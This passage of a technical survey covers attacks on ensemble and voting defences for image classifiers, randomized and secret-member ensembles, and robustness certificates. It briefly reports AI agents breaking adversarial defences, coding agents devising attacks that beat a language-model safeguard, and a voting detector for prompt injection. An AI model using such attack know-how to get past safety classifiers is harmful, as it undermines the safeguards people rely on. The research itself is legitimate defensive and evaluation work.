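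Devvrit and colleagues therefore tried attacking the weakest member. At each step, the attacker picks, from the members that still vote correctly, the one that gives the right label the lowest probability, and takes a small step against it. The weakest member may be different at the next step. The attacker continues until the vote changes or the steps run out.

They tested both methods with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard set that needs little tuning. They left out the other two because adding them had made the attack succeed on only one more image in 1,000. The table gives the accuracy of three votes on CIFAR-10 under attack. PGD, TRADES and MART are adversarial training methods.

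| Members of the vote | Attack on summed logits | Attack on weakest member |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 58.9% | 54.9% |
| Two TRADES, one PGD | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| One each of PGD, MART and TRADES | 65.2% | 57.3% |

Testing with the attack on summed logits overestimated robustness by four points when the members were alike and by eight or nine when they were mixed. An evaluator who used only this attack would have concluded that diversity improved robustness by more than six points. The gain measured with the better attack was about two and a half points.

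An attacker can also choose a majority in advance and attack only those members. With three members there are only three pairs to try, but with 50 there are about 120 trillion possible groups of 26. In the tests by Devvrit and colleagues, this attack was also less effective than attacking the weakest member, and left the mixed vote at 60.6%.

MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, uses every member but changes their weights during the search. Yu and colleagues first replace each hard vote with a steep but smooth approximation, then give more weight to the members whose outputs look easiest to turn against the ensemble's decision. Adding this step to an otherwise complete attack lowered the measured accuracy of three voting ensembles by six to nine points. It made hardly any difference when the same networks summed their logits, which makes sense because the sum already has a usable gradient.

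An attack that uses no gradients can help check for gradient masking. If it succeeds more often than the gradient attacks, something is probably masking the gradients. Devvrit and colleagues ran one such attack, RayS, on about 2,500 images. The mixed vote kept 62.6% accuracy, well above the 57.3% it kept under their best gradient attack. They took this as evidence against masking. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because RayS may simply be a weaker attack.

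### XEnsemble with some or all of its models exposed

In *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, Wei and Liu (2020) measured how protection declines as an attacker learns about more members. Their defence, XEnsemble, protects one target network by comparing its predictions with those of several others. It outputs a label if the predictions agree well enough and otherwise flags the input as suspicious.

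For this test, Wei and Liu used a DenseNet as the target and five ResNets of different depths as checkers, with teams of four models. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to fool every model the attacker knew. The results are averages over six versions of the attack on CIFAR-10.

| Models the attacker knew | How XEnsemble chose its team | Defence success |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | not stated | 96.2% |
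| Target and two of five checkers | At random for each query | 84.2% |
| Target and two of five checkers | Fixed | 60.5% |
| Target and all five checkers | Either way | 0% |

Defence success here includes inputs that XEnsemble either flagged or labelled correctly, so the 0% means that every attack image received a wrong label without a warning. Choosing the team at random gave no protection by then, because an image that fools all the models also fools any team drawn from them.

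In the $L_2$ versions, the changes that fooled the whole system were about 60% larger, by Wei and Liu's measure, than those that fooled the target alone. They also took roughly twice as long to compute, at 12 to 18 seconds per image. The extra models made the attack harder, but not nearly enough to stop it.

Wei and Liu call the results encouraging, partly because they had switched off the system's filters, which clean up each input, and its rule for picking the most diverse team. They expect a larger pool of models to help too. The test with every model exposed included none of these, so the complete system might do better than 0%. But an attacker who knows about the filters could include them in the search, so the test needs repeating with an attack designed for the whole system.

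### Ensembles trained for diversity

Yu and colleagues used MORA to attack votes of three, five and eight small networks trained with ADP, GAL, DVERGE or TRS. They ran the attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows the robust accuracy of the eight-member votes at three $L_\infty$ budgets.

| Training | Ordinary images | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
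| ADP | 93.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 20.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| TRS | 72.1% | 10.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.6% | 46.1% | 11.5% | 1.6% |

At a budget of 0.02, about two-thirds of the usual 8/255, ten of the twelve voting ensembles kept an accuracy of 2% or less. The exceptions were DVERGE with five members (4.8%) and with eight (11.5%). Yu and colleagues think DVERGE did better because its method resembles adversarial training. It also takes about five times as much computation to train as ADP.

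These training methods can reduce transfer, but they don't remove the inputs on which several members fail together. An attacker who can search for those inputs directly usually finds them with fairly little computation. The strongest version of MORA took under three hours on one graphics processor to attack the most resistant ensemble.

Voting was also the least robust way to combine most of these ensembles. With eight DVERGE members and a budget of 0.01, the vote kept 46.1%, averaged probabilities 55.6% and summed logits 60.5%. Yu and colleagues found this surprising, since an attacker must fool half the members to defeat a vote but can sometimes defeat summed logits by fooling two of eight. The parallel boundaries described above may explain the result. On a given image, a few members may be far from their decision boundaries while most are close. The large margins of those few help keep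 the sum correct, but in a vote each member counts only once.

### Other ensemble defences that failed

Evaluators had broken several ensembles before MORA. According to Devvrit and colleagues, He and colleagues showed in 2017 that several ensembles of weak defences were not robust. Tramèr and colleagues broke three more in 2020: ADP, EMPIR and a defence that uses error-correcting codes.

EMPIR takes a majority vote among networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues broke it using existing techniques to attack the sum of the networks' logits.

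In the error-correcting defence, each label has its own string of bits, and each member predicts one bit. The ensemble outputs the label whose string is closest to the predicted one. If any two labels' strings differ in at least $d$ places, the ensemble still outputs the right label when fewer than $d/2$ bits are wrong, which is the half-gap rule in another form. As in a vote, the guarantee fails because one crafted image can flip many bits together.

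"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, builds an ensemble out of a single network. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and takes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the layers' scores and gives each label its third-highest score, so that one or two layers can't decide the result alone.

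Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its official code and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows how the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as they improved the attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% |
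| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, aimed at a version that averages the layers | 32.6% |
| Gradients also averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% |

The largest single drop, of over 21 points, came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that, and then tried the resulting images on the real defence. This method is close to attacking a vote through its summed logits. The tests covered only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

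Zhang and colleagues also tested the original evaluation. They rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness. The same check would suit a voting ensemble.

Fort discovered that the first version of the re-test allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit, because each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Zhang and colleagues corrected the mistake and now check the finished images with a separate program. The figures above come from the corrected version, so the main conclusion still holds. Zhang and colleagues still think the multi-resolution idea is useful for other purposes, such as interpreting and generating images.

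### Voting over adversarially trained networks

Most of the ensembles above relied on diversity to make up for members that were individually easy to fool. Devvrit and colleagues instead started with members that already had some robustness. They report scores of both 57.3% and 57.4% for their original vote, about two and a half points above its best member. The trio they later selected scored 59.8%, 2.2 points above its own best member.

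These gains seem to require networks trained with different methods. A vote of three TRADES networks scored 54.9%, less than a point above a single one. Summing the logits of three TRADES networks did better, at 56.4%. With PGD, MART and TRADES networks together, voting did better than summing the logits. This is roughly what we would expect from the examples with parallel boundaries, since the PGD network was much weaker than the other two.

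A weak network can still be a useful member as long as it fails on different inputs from the others. One trio combined the PGD network, which had 46.9% robust accuracy, with two networks at about 54.6%, and their vote reached 59.2%.

These gains may not survive a stronger attack. Yu and colleagues' results on other ensembles, including adversarially trained versions of DVERGE, give some cause for concern. The table shows three such members at a budget of 0.03.

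| How the members combine | Original evaluation, reproduced | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.1% | 55.4% | 40.0% | 38.2% |
| Summed logits | 44.8% | 44.7% | 42.7% | 42.6% |

The vote seemed 14 points more robust than the sum under the original evaluation, but it was four points less robust under MORA. As the number of members rose from three to eight, the vote's robust accuracy fell from 38.2% to 34.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 83.7% to 86.5%.

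A fall as large as DVERGE's seems unlikely for the ensembles of Devvrit and colleagues, because their best attack already used each member's own gradient. But the gain they report is small, and the comparison is biased toward the vote, because researchers have spent years refining attacks on single networks, whereas the attacks on votes were new. If a better attack lowered the vote's accuracy by three points and left that of the single members unchanged, the advantage would disappear. For now, voting over adversarially trained networks seems to be a modest improvement, and it may be smaller than reported.

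### The best robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and records a lower figure if a better attack produces one. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the leader in April 2026 was a single large network with 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy on ordinary images. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this network first in June.

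No entry in the top ten is a majority vote. Two are ensembles, but they are designed to recover the ordinary accuracy that networks tend to lose in adversarial training. The table compares these two with the top entry and with the best plain network of the same design as their robust part.

| Rank | Defence | Ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single network (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
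| 5 | Single network (WideResNet-70-16) | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, an ensemble of two networks | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing, two networks and a mixing network | 95.2% | 68.1% |

Both ensembles are almost two points more accurate on ordinary inputs than the fifth-ranked network, but one to three points less robust. That may be a good trade, but it is nearly the opposite of what voting defences are meant to provide.

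Improvements to single networks have also raised robust accuracy much more than voting has. When Devvrit and colleagues reached 59.8%, they gave 56.2% as the best robust accuracy of any public model trained without additional data. The current best model is more than 17 points above 56.2%, largely because of bigger networks and synthetic training images. A vote over several networks of that quality might do better still, though each extra member would add to the already heavy computation.

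The RobustBench leaderboard may not show the true limit. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it, none published after 2024. Either nobody has beaten the leader since then, or researchers have stopped submitting their results.

### AI agents as attackers

Breaking a defence used to take an expert days or weeks, so even weak defences had a little practical value. Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence no longer requires new research ideas, only careful use of known techniques, which makes it well suited to AI agents.

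Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents break defences against adversarial images. They searched about 612,000 research papers for such defences and got 51 implementations from 46 papers running. They added 24 tidier implementations from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's description and code, and has to produce images that defeat it. The score depends only on whether the images work.

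The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two did almost equally well on the exercises. Real research code is messy and often poorly documented, which seems to have been the main obstacle.

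The benchmark covers all kinds of image defences, so its results don't include a separate success rate for voting ensembles. The results also come from 2024 and 2025 models. Agents have become much better at working with unfamiliar code since then, so the current rate is probably well above 37%.

Agents can now devise better attacks, at least against language models. In *Claudini*, researchers let coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex experiment with more than 30 existing attack methods. The agents' best method succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests against a safeguard model from OpenAI, while existing methods stayed below 50%. An agent attacking a voting ensemble may not need to invent a new attack, since Yu and colleagues have published the code for MORA.

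## Noise, random selection and secret members

A partial white-box attacker is easier to resist than a complete one, so several defences try to keep the attacker's knowledge partial. They differ in what they hide and for how long.

| Defence | What the attacker can't know | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query-time noise | The next noise draw | At every query |
| Random selection | Which member will answer | At every query, or once per device |
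| Changing subsets | Which members will vote | At every query |
| Secret members | The members' parameters | When the operator retrains them |

Even a complete white-box attacker doesn't know future draws. Secret parameters protect the ensemble only until somebody leaks them.

### Noise at query time

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a network's logits. To obscure them, Liang and Samavi produce "noisy logits" by adding Gaussian noise to the input image, which makes every layer's output noisy. They don't add noise to the logits directly because an attacker could send the same image many times and average the noise away. The final label must come from the same noisy pass, since otherwise an attacker could work backwards through the softmax to the genuine logits.

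An attacker who averages many replies gets the mean of $Z(x+\epsilon)$ over the noise $\epsilon$. This usually differs from $Z(x)$ because networks aren't linear, so the noise does hide $Z(x)$. But the attacker doesn't need $Z(x)$. The system will also add noise to the attack image, so the attacker wants to change the average over noisy copies.

An attacker who knows the members and the noise distribution can estimate the gradient of this average without sending a single query. At each step, the attacker draws $n$ noise samples and computes

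$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(x+\epsilon_k, y)$$

If single draws have standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ draws has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. One draw has the wrong sign about 46% of the time, an average of 100 draws about 16%, and an average of 900 about 0.1%. Projected gradient descent uses only the signs, so with enough draws the noise has little effect on it.

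Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used methods of this kind in 2018 to defeat most of the defences proposed at the time, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022). Liang and Samavi report no test against an attacker who uses such methods, so their results probably overstate the protection that noise gives.

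Noise can still help in two ways after averaging. First, the averaged classifier may be harder to fool than the original, and with Gaussian noise this can sometimes be proved. Second, an attacker who has to estimate gradients through queries needs more of them. Testing each of 3,072 pixel values separately takes about 3,000 queries per step, or about 300,000 if each query is repeated 100 times to average out the noise. More efficient attacks need fewer queries, but noise still makes a limit on queries more effective.

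Zhou and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights, drawing it afresh for each request. One trained network can then act as any number of slightly different ones, with almost no extra computation. The team reports accuracy gains of up to 74.2% on images that an attacker had changed as little as possible to fool the noiseless network. A slight shift of the decision boundary can be enough to classify such images correctly. An attacker who expects the noise can change the images more or average over random weights.

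### One member drawn at random

In the main scheme of Zhou and colleagues, the system draws one of $M$ networks for each request, and the attacker has a full copy of one of them. The network that later classifies the attack image is the same one with probability $1/M$. If the copied network is right on a share $a$ of the attack images and the others on a share $t$, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{a}{M} + \Big(1-\frac1M\Big)t$$

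With ten networks and $a=0$, the expected accuracy is 85.5% if $t$ is 95%, but only 9% if $t$ is 10%, roughly what Ravikumar and colleagues' transfer rates imply for undefended networks. Accuracy therefore depends much more on transfer than on the chance of selecting the same network. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme works only if some networks stay secret and their decision boundaries differ widely.

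The $1/M$ figure also applies to only one attempt. If the system picks a network at random for each query, the attacker can resubmit the same image. An image that fools one network in ten has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts, and a 90% chance within 22. This is a serious weakness where one success is enough, such as when someone wants to get a malicious file past a filter.

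Jasser and Garibay (2021), in *Resilience from Diversity*, also draw one of ten networks. They say the attacker knows all the weights, but they craft each image against a single random member, so their attacker doesn't use that knowledge. During training, they push some of the members' first-layer weights apart whenever these become too similar. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 12.4% to 35.8%. With adversarially trained members, accuracy rose only from 58.9% to 59.2%.

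An attack that averages gradients left accuracy at 35.2%, almost the same as under the ordinary attack. We would expect this if the attack averaged repeated gradients from one fixed member. An attacker who knew the whole pool would average gradients over all ten members.

### When the attacker knows the whole pool

Let the system draw member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. An attacker who knows the pool looks for the permitted change that minimises the expected accuracy

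$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf 1\{F_i(x+\delta)=y\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if member $i$ is still right and 0 otherwise. With equal probabilities, the expected error is simply the share of members that the change fools. A majority vote behaves differently. Suppose there are three members and no change fools more than one of them. The vote is then always right, while a random draw is wrong a third of the time. If one change fools two members into the same wrong label, the vote is always wrong and a random draw is wrong two-thirds of the time.

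*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the tightest possible bounds for random selection when only the members' individual robustness is known. Random selection can't be less robust than the worst member, a guarantee that majority voting lacks. If an attacker can fool each of $M$ members on a share $\eta$ of images, and the system picks each member equally often, the expected error lies between $\eta/M$ and $\eta$. The error is $\eta/M$ when all the members are vulnerable on the same images but no single change to an image fools two of them.

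*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) makes a game-theoretic case for choosing between networks at random. Suppose an attacker can alter any image to fool either network A or network B, but no single change fools both. An operator who always uses the same network is wrong on every attacked image, while one who tosses a coin to choose the network for each image is wrong on about half of them.

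Their general argument treats defence and attack as a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing an image. The attacker therefore changes only images near the decision boundary, moving them just across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where these images land, which gives the attacker a reason to change strategy again. No pair of fixed strategies is stable, and for every fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. Without the penalty, an attacker who can change every image may settle into a stable but trivial strategy. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the analysis to attackers who also randomise, and studies how to train finite mixtures of classifiers.

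Pinot and colleagues proved that a better mixture exists, but a particular training method may not find it. They trained one network adversarially and a second on the adversarial examples made against the first. Under a projected gradient descent attack on CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

### Why the measured gain disappeared

Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the usual attack on random mixtures can miss easy adversarial examples. The attack follows the gradient of the average loss over all members. For linear classifiers with weight vectors $w_i$, this gradient is

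$$g = -y\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$$

where the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and each $\lambda_i$ is between 0 and 1. The attacker is effectively attacking one blended classifier, which may not be in the pool at all.

When one classifier is drawn at random, a better search for the highest average loss can give a worse attack. For example, suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors, the image is at distance 1 from each boundary, and the attacker can move it by up to 1.2. A full move straight towards either boundary fools that classifier, so a random draw is wrong half the time. A full move halfway between the two directions lowers each score by only 0.85 and fools neither, but it has the higher average logistic loss, 0.62 compared with 0.56. In one experiment, an attack with ten random restarts left 62.95% accuracy, while the basic attack left 61.10%.

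Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the system draws most often. It estimates the direction to that member's nearest decision boundary and adjusts the current change to the image so that the image should cross that boundary. It keeps the adjustment only if the expected accuracy doesn't rise. If the members are linear classifiers that all label the image correctly, ARC finds a change that fools at least one of them whenever a permitted change can. It may not find the most damaging change, so its results are still upper bounds on robustness.

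The table compares an adversarially trained network with a random mixture of two networks, trained by the method of Pinot and colleagues. The budget is 8/255, except for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where it is 4/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Images | Single network | Mixture, average-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
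|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mixture seemed more than ten points better than a single network, but under ARC it was worse on all four datasets. It drew the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time, and always drawing that network would have been better under ARC. This agrees with the theorem, which allows a mixture to be worse than its best member.

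Dbouk and Shanbhag also drew at random from three networks trained with DVERGE to have different weaknesses. Each network was right on about 87% of the images made against another, but on almost none of those made against itself. The mixture's accuracy was 43.4% under the average-loss attack and 14.9% under ARC. At least two of the three networks must therefore have been right on no more than 22% of ARC's images, so a majority vote over the three would have failed on most of them too.

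### Different networks on different devices

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *‘What’s in the box?!’*, suggest giving each customer or device one network from a set. An attacker who buys one copy learns about only that network and needs more copies to learn about the others. Resubmitting an image to the same device doesn't help, because the device always uses the same network.

They train the networks together and penalise transfer directly. For each pair, they take the gradient $g_j$ of network $j$'s loss and penalise any harm it does to network $i$:

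$$\max\big(L_i(x+\epsilon g_j, y)-L_i(x,y),\;0\big)$$

They use a similar penalty for attacks that use only the signs of the gradient. For the first few epochs, they also penalise small angles between gradients. With three networks, accuracy on transferred images was 21% with the angle penalty alone, 85.9% with the transfer penalties alone and 96.2% with both. The table shows the accuracy of each of four such networks (A to D) when an attacker knew some or all of them.

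| Networks the attacker knew | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 95.9% | 90.8% |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| All four | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In this test, an attack that broke one network broke almost none of the others, as a majority vote requires. Knowing more of the networks didn't help the attacker break the remaining ones. But this lack of transfer gave no protection once the attacker knew all four networks.

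High-confidence attacks transferred more. After the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa=40$, the other networks' average accuracy was 84.3% in sets of four and 79.1% in sets of eight. Abdelnabi and Fritz also assume that the attacker lacks the training data. An attacker with that data could train a similar set of networks and search for changes that fool all of them.

### Subsets that change with every input

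In a moving-target ensemble, a different group of members votes each time. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) draws four of ten networks for every input, which gives 210 possible groups, then takes a majority vote and breaks ties at random.

For white-box attacks, Tahayori and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all ten networks but attacks only four, to match the size of the vote. The attacker could instead attack all ten, but they consider stronger attackers of this kind unrealistic and leave them to future work.

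The random subset may not help even against the chosen attacker. The table shows how often the result is wrong when the broken members all give the same wrong label and the others are right.

| Broken members out of ten | One drawn at random | Four drawn, majority vote | All ten vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 93.3% | 100% |

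If the attacker breaks only four of the ten members, letting all ten vote is safer than letting a random four vote. The random subset is better only when a full vote would fail, and even then it is usually wrong. It does save computation, since each input needs four networks instead of ten.

Tahayori and colleagues compared their changing vote with a single random draw and a single fixed network, but not with a vote of all ten networks. Under an attack that changes the most influential pixels of MNIST digits, the changing vote was 94.9% accurate, the random draw 74.6% and the fixed network 0.3%. Some of their other attacks seem to have been weak, since the undefended fixed network kept 98.2% accuracy under a one-step attack on MNIST. On Twitter messages with three possible sentiments, a one-step attack cut the changing vote's accuracy from 66.1% to 22.2%, which is worse than random guessing.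 They explain that attacks on a few of the text models also harmed most of the others.

In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues train ten predictors on different subsets of the input features and use about a third of them for each query. They add up the predictors' probabilities instead of counting votes. The attacker knows nothing about the predictors and can only send inputs and see the labels. On a synthetic dataset of 600 points with ten features, the attack always succeeded against the original classifier but only 32.5% of the time against the full ensemble.

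Random selection accounted for little of this improvement, because the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time without it. Random selection did slow the attack, which needed more queries against the full ensemble than against the original classifier in 78% of cases, compared with 65.5% without random selection.

The attack uses binary search, and a misleading answer can send the search in the wrong direction. An attacker could fix this by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. The system makes an independent draw for every query, so the jury theorem helps the attacker here. If each answer is right 70% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 92% of the time.

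### A hidden random ensemble

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, keep the whole ensemble secret. For each of the $M$ members, they split the labels at random into two groups and train a network to tell the groups apart. One member might learn to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. Each label therefore gets its own random string of $M$ bits, one for each member. As in the error-correcting defence, the ensemble picks the label whose string is closest to the members' answers, but it abstains if a share $r$ or more of the answers differ from that string.

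The training data and method are public, and only the random bits are secret. With ten labels and 100 members there are 1,000 bits, so each label has a string of 100 bits, one per member. Any two labels' strings differ in about half their places. An attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog must therefore flip the outputs of most of the members that separate the two labels, without knowing which members those are.

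The proof starts with a single random member that separates cats from dogs. Suppose any permitted change fails to flip such a member with probability at least $\delta$. The chance that an attack on the ensemble succeeds is then at most

$$\exp\left(-2M\Big(\frac{\delta}{2}-r\Big)^2\right)$$

provided $r$ is below $\delta/2$. With 100 members and $r=0.1$, the bound is about 1% if $\delta$ is 0.5 but 61% if $\delta$ is 0.3. The attacker may send many queries but must choose them all before seeing any answers. This rules out attacks that use each answer to choose the next query.

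Nobody has proved the assumption about $\delta$. When Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40 random members, it held for most pairs of labels but often failed when the attacker's target label was "frog". They suspect that the networks learn to detect frogs however the labels are grouped. They also tested ten rounds of queries that could depend on earlier answers, but used a simple two-layer substitute network and a one-step attack.

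The step of the proof meant to show that an answer hardly ever depends on any one member also looks optimistic, because it treats all strings of member outputs as equally likely. On an image that looks like a cat, the outputs mostly match the string for "cat". An attacker could choose images on which the ensemble nearly abstains, and there one member may well decide the answer.

The proof doesn't cover leaked members, because it assumes that the attacker chooses the change without seeing any of the bits. An attacker with a copy of one member can show it a picture from each class and see how it groups the labels. Any members that haven't leaked might still protect the ensemble, since their bits are independent of the leaked ones. With 100 members, $r=0.1$ and $\delta=0.5$, an attacker without leaks would get about 25 wrong bits on average, and the ensemble accepts fewer than ten. If 60 members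 leaked and the attacker could control all their outputs, the other 40 would contribute only about ten wrong bits, which is close to the limit.

### Can retraining replace a key?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key should need to be secret, and it should be easy to change. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. For an ensemble, the architecture and training method would be public, and the key would be the members' weights or the random seeds used to produce them.

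Keeping an ordinary network's weights secret gives weaker protection than keeping a good cipher key secret, because a wrong guess at the key reveals almost nothing about the message, while an attack built on a network with different weights often still works. Ravikumar and colleagues found this for networks that differed only in their random seeds. An operator who retrains a leaked member with a new seed may therefore gain very little, and an attacker can train substitute networks without waiting for a leak.

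A new key should make the attacker's old knowledge useless. The random bits of Shi and colleagues come closest to this, because the operator can draw new bits that are independent of the old ones. But changing them means retraining the members, which takes far longer than generating a cipher key. Weight noise is much quicker to change, but it leaves the network almost the same.

Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest releasing a new network when attackers start breaking an existing one often. They tested something similar by training a fifth network while leaving four others unchanged. Accuracy on transferred images averaged 88.7% across the set, compared with 95.1% when they trained all five together by their best method. Retraining one member against the leaked ones can give real protection, at least against an attacker who doesn't copy the training method.

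The operator also has to know when to change the key, but someone who copies a network's weights may leave no trace. Morphence, an earlier moving-target defence that Tahayori and colleagues describe, replaces its pool of networks after a fixed number of queries, so it does not rely on detection.

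## Guarantees that hold when every member is known

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the output. It holds even if the attacker knows every member and the voting rule. A better attack can lower a measured robust accuracy, but it can't invalidate a certificate. A certified output can still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies.

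Most certificates for ensembles limit how much an attack can change the input that all members share, whereas partition certificates limit how many members an attack can reach.

### Combining the members' own radii

A member's radius is the distance within which no change to the input alters its label. Suppose five members agree on a label and have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. By the half-gap rule, three of them must switch to change the result. A change smaller than 0.4 can affect only the first two, so the vote is safe below 0.4. In general, if at least $m$ members must change their labels to alter the vote, and $R_{(m)}$ is the $m$-th smallest radius, then

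$$R_{\text{vote}} \ge R_{(m)}$$

This is only a lower bound, because the attacker needs one change that fools three members at once. If the five members are linear classifiers with perpendicular weight vectors, the shortest such change has length $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2+0.4^2}$, or about 0.46. If the two nearest boundaries lie in one direction and the other three in the opposite direction, the attacker has to move the input by 0.9. The bound is exact only when a move straight to the third boundary also crosses the first two.

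*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same quantity as the exact radius. The paper uses a vote to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model reads, such as a web page. The voters are layers of a single language model. Each layer computes a linear score from its internal state and votes for an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. A set number of votes triggers the alarm.

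The proof shows that a change smaller than $R_{(m)}$ cannot trigger the alarm, but not that some change of that size can. In the perpendicular example above, none could. The equals sign should therefore be "at least", which means the vote is at least as robust as stated.

The guarantee also covers only harmless text that an attacker tries to make look malicious, not an injection that the attacker tries to hide. It limits changes to the model's internal states, not changes to the text. It applies when the system counts votes, but by default the system adds up the layers' scores.

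### Certifying the members together

Using the bound requires certifying each member first. Jonas and Evans did this for small MNIST networks with a method that computes a region containing every output the network could produce on a permitted input. If the right label scores highest throughout the region, the image is certifiably robust. The region also contains outputs that no permitted input produces, so the method can fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies a vulnerable one.

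In one five-member ensemble, each member learned to resist attacks on only two of the ten digits. The member for 0 and 5, for example, had a certified accuracy of 88.0% on those digits but only 16.7% on the whole test set. A majority needs three certified members, but each digit had only one specialist, so certifying the members individually proved almost nothing about the majority vote.

The same five members did much better under other rules. The table gives certified accuracy for an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1.

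| Ensemble | How it combines the members | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on all digits | – | 72.7% |
| Five specialists | Strict majority | almost none |
| Five specialists | All must agree, otherwise reject | 84.1% |
| Five specialists | Average of the outputs | 85.3% |

The unanimity rule needs only one certified member, because an attacker must make all five give the same wrong label. The rule also rejected 8.1% of ordinary images. For the last row, Jonas and Evans treated the five members and the averaging step as one large network and certified that network. Ten specialists, one for each digit, raised the figure only to 85.6%.

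They also prove that a certificate for the average also applies when the members must agree unanimously. If the total score for "7" is higher than for "1" on every permitted image, then on each image at least one member must score "7" higher than "1", so the members can never all output "1".

The certified 85.3% does not carry over to a strict majority vote over the same networks. Suppose one member scores "7" above "1" by 10 logits, and the other four each score "1" above "7" by 1 logit. The summed logits put "7" ahead by 6, but "1" wins the vote four to one. The majority vote may well be fragile, since four of the five members have no special training for the digit under attack.

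The theorem suggests a way to certify a strict majority jointly. With five members, if the average of each of the ten trios has a certificate, no three members can agree on a wrong label, so no wrong label can win. An attacker might still force a rejection. Specialists with separate digits would probably fail this test too, because four of the ten trios leave out the one strong member for any given digit. The number of groups to check also grows too quickly for this to work with a large ensemble.

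Exact methods avoid the loose regions but are slow. Jonas and Evans tried one on two networks with only two and three layers. Within four minutes per image, it could not always find the smallest change to the image that would fool the averaged network.

### The flaw in cascades

A cascade runs several certified members in a fixed order. The first member that can certify its own label gives the ensemble's answer, and the ensemble reports that member's certificate as its own. If none can, the last member answers without a certificate. Wong and colleagues built cascades like this in 2018, and the cascades seemed to raise certified accuracy.

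*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is true, because a small change to the input can change which member answers.

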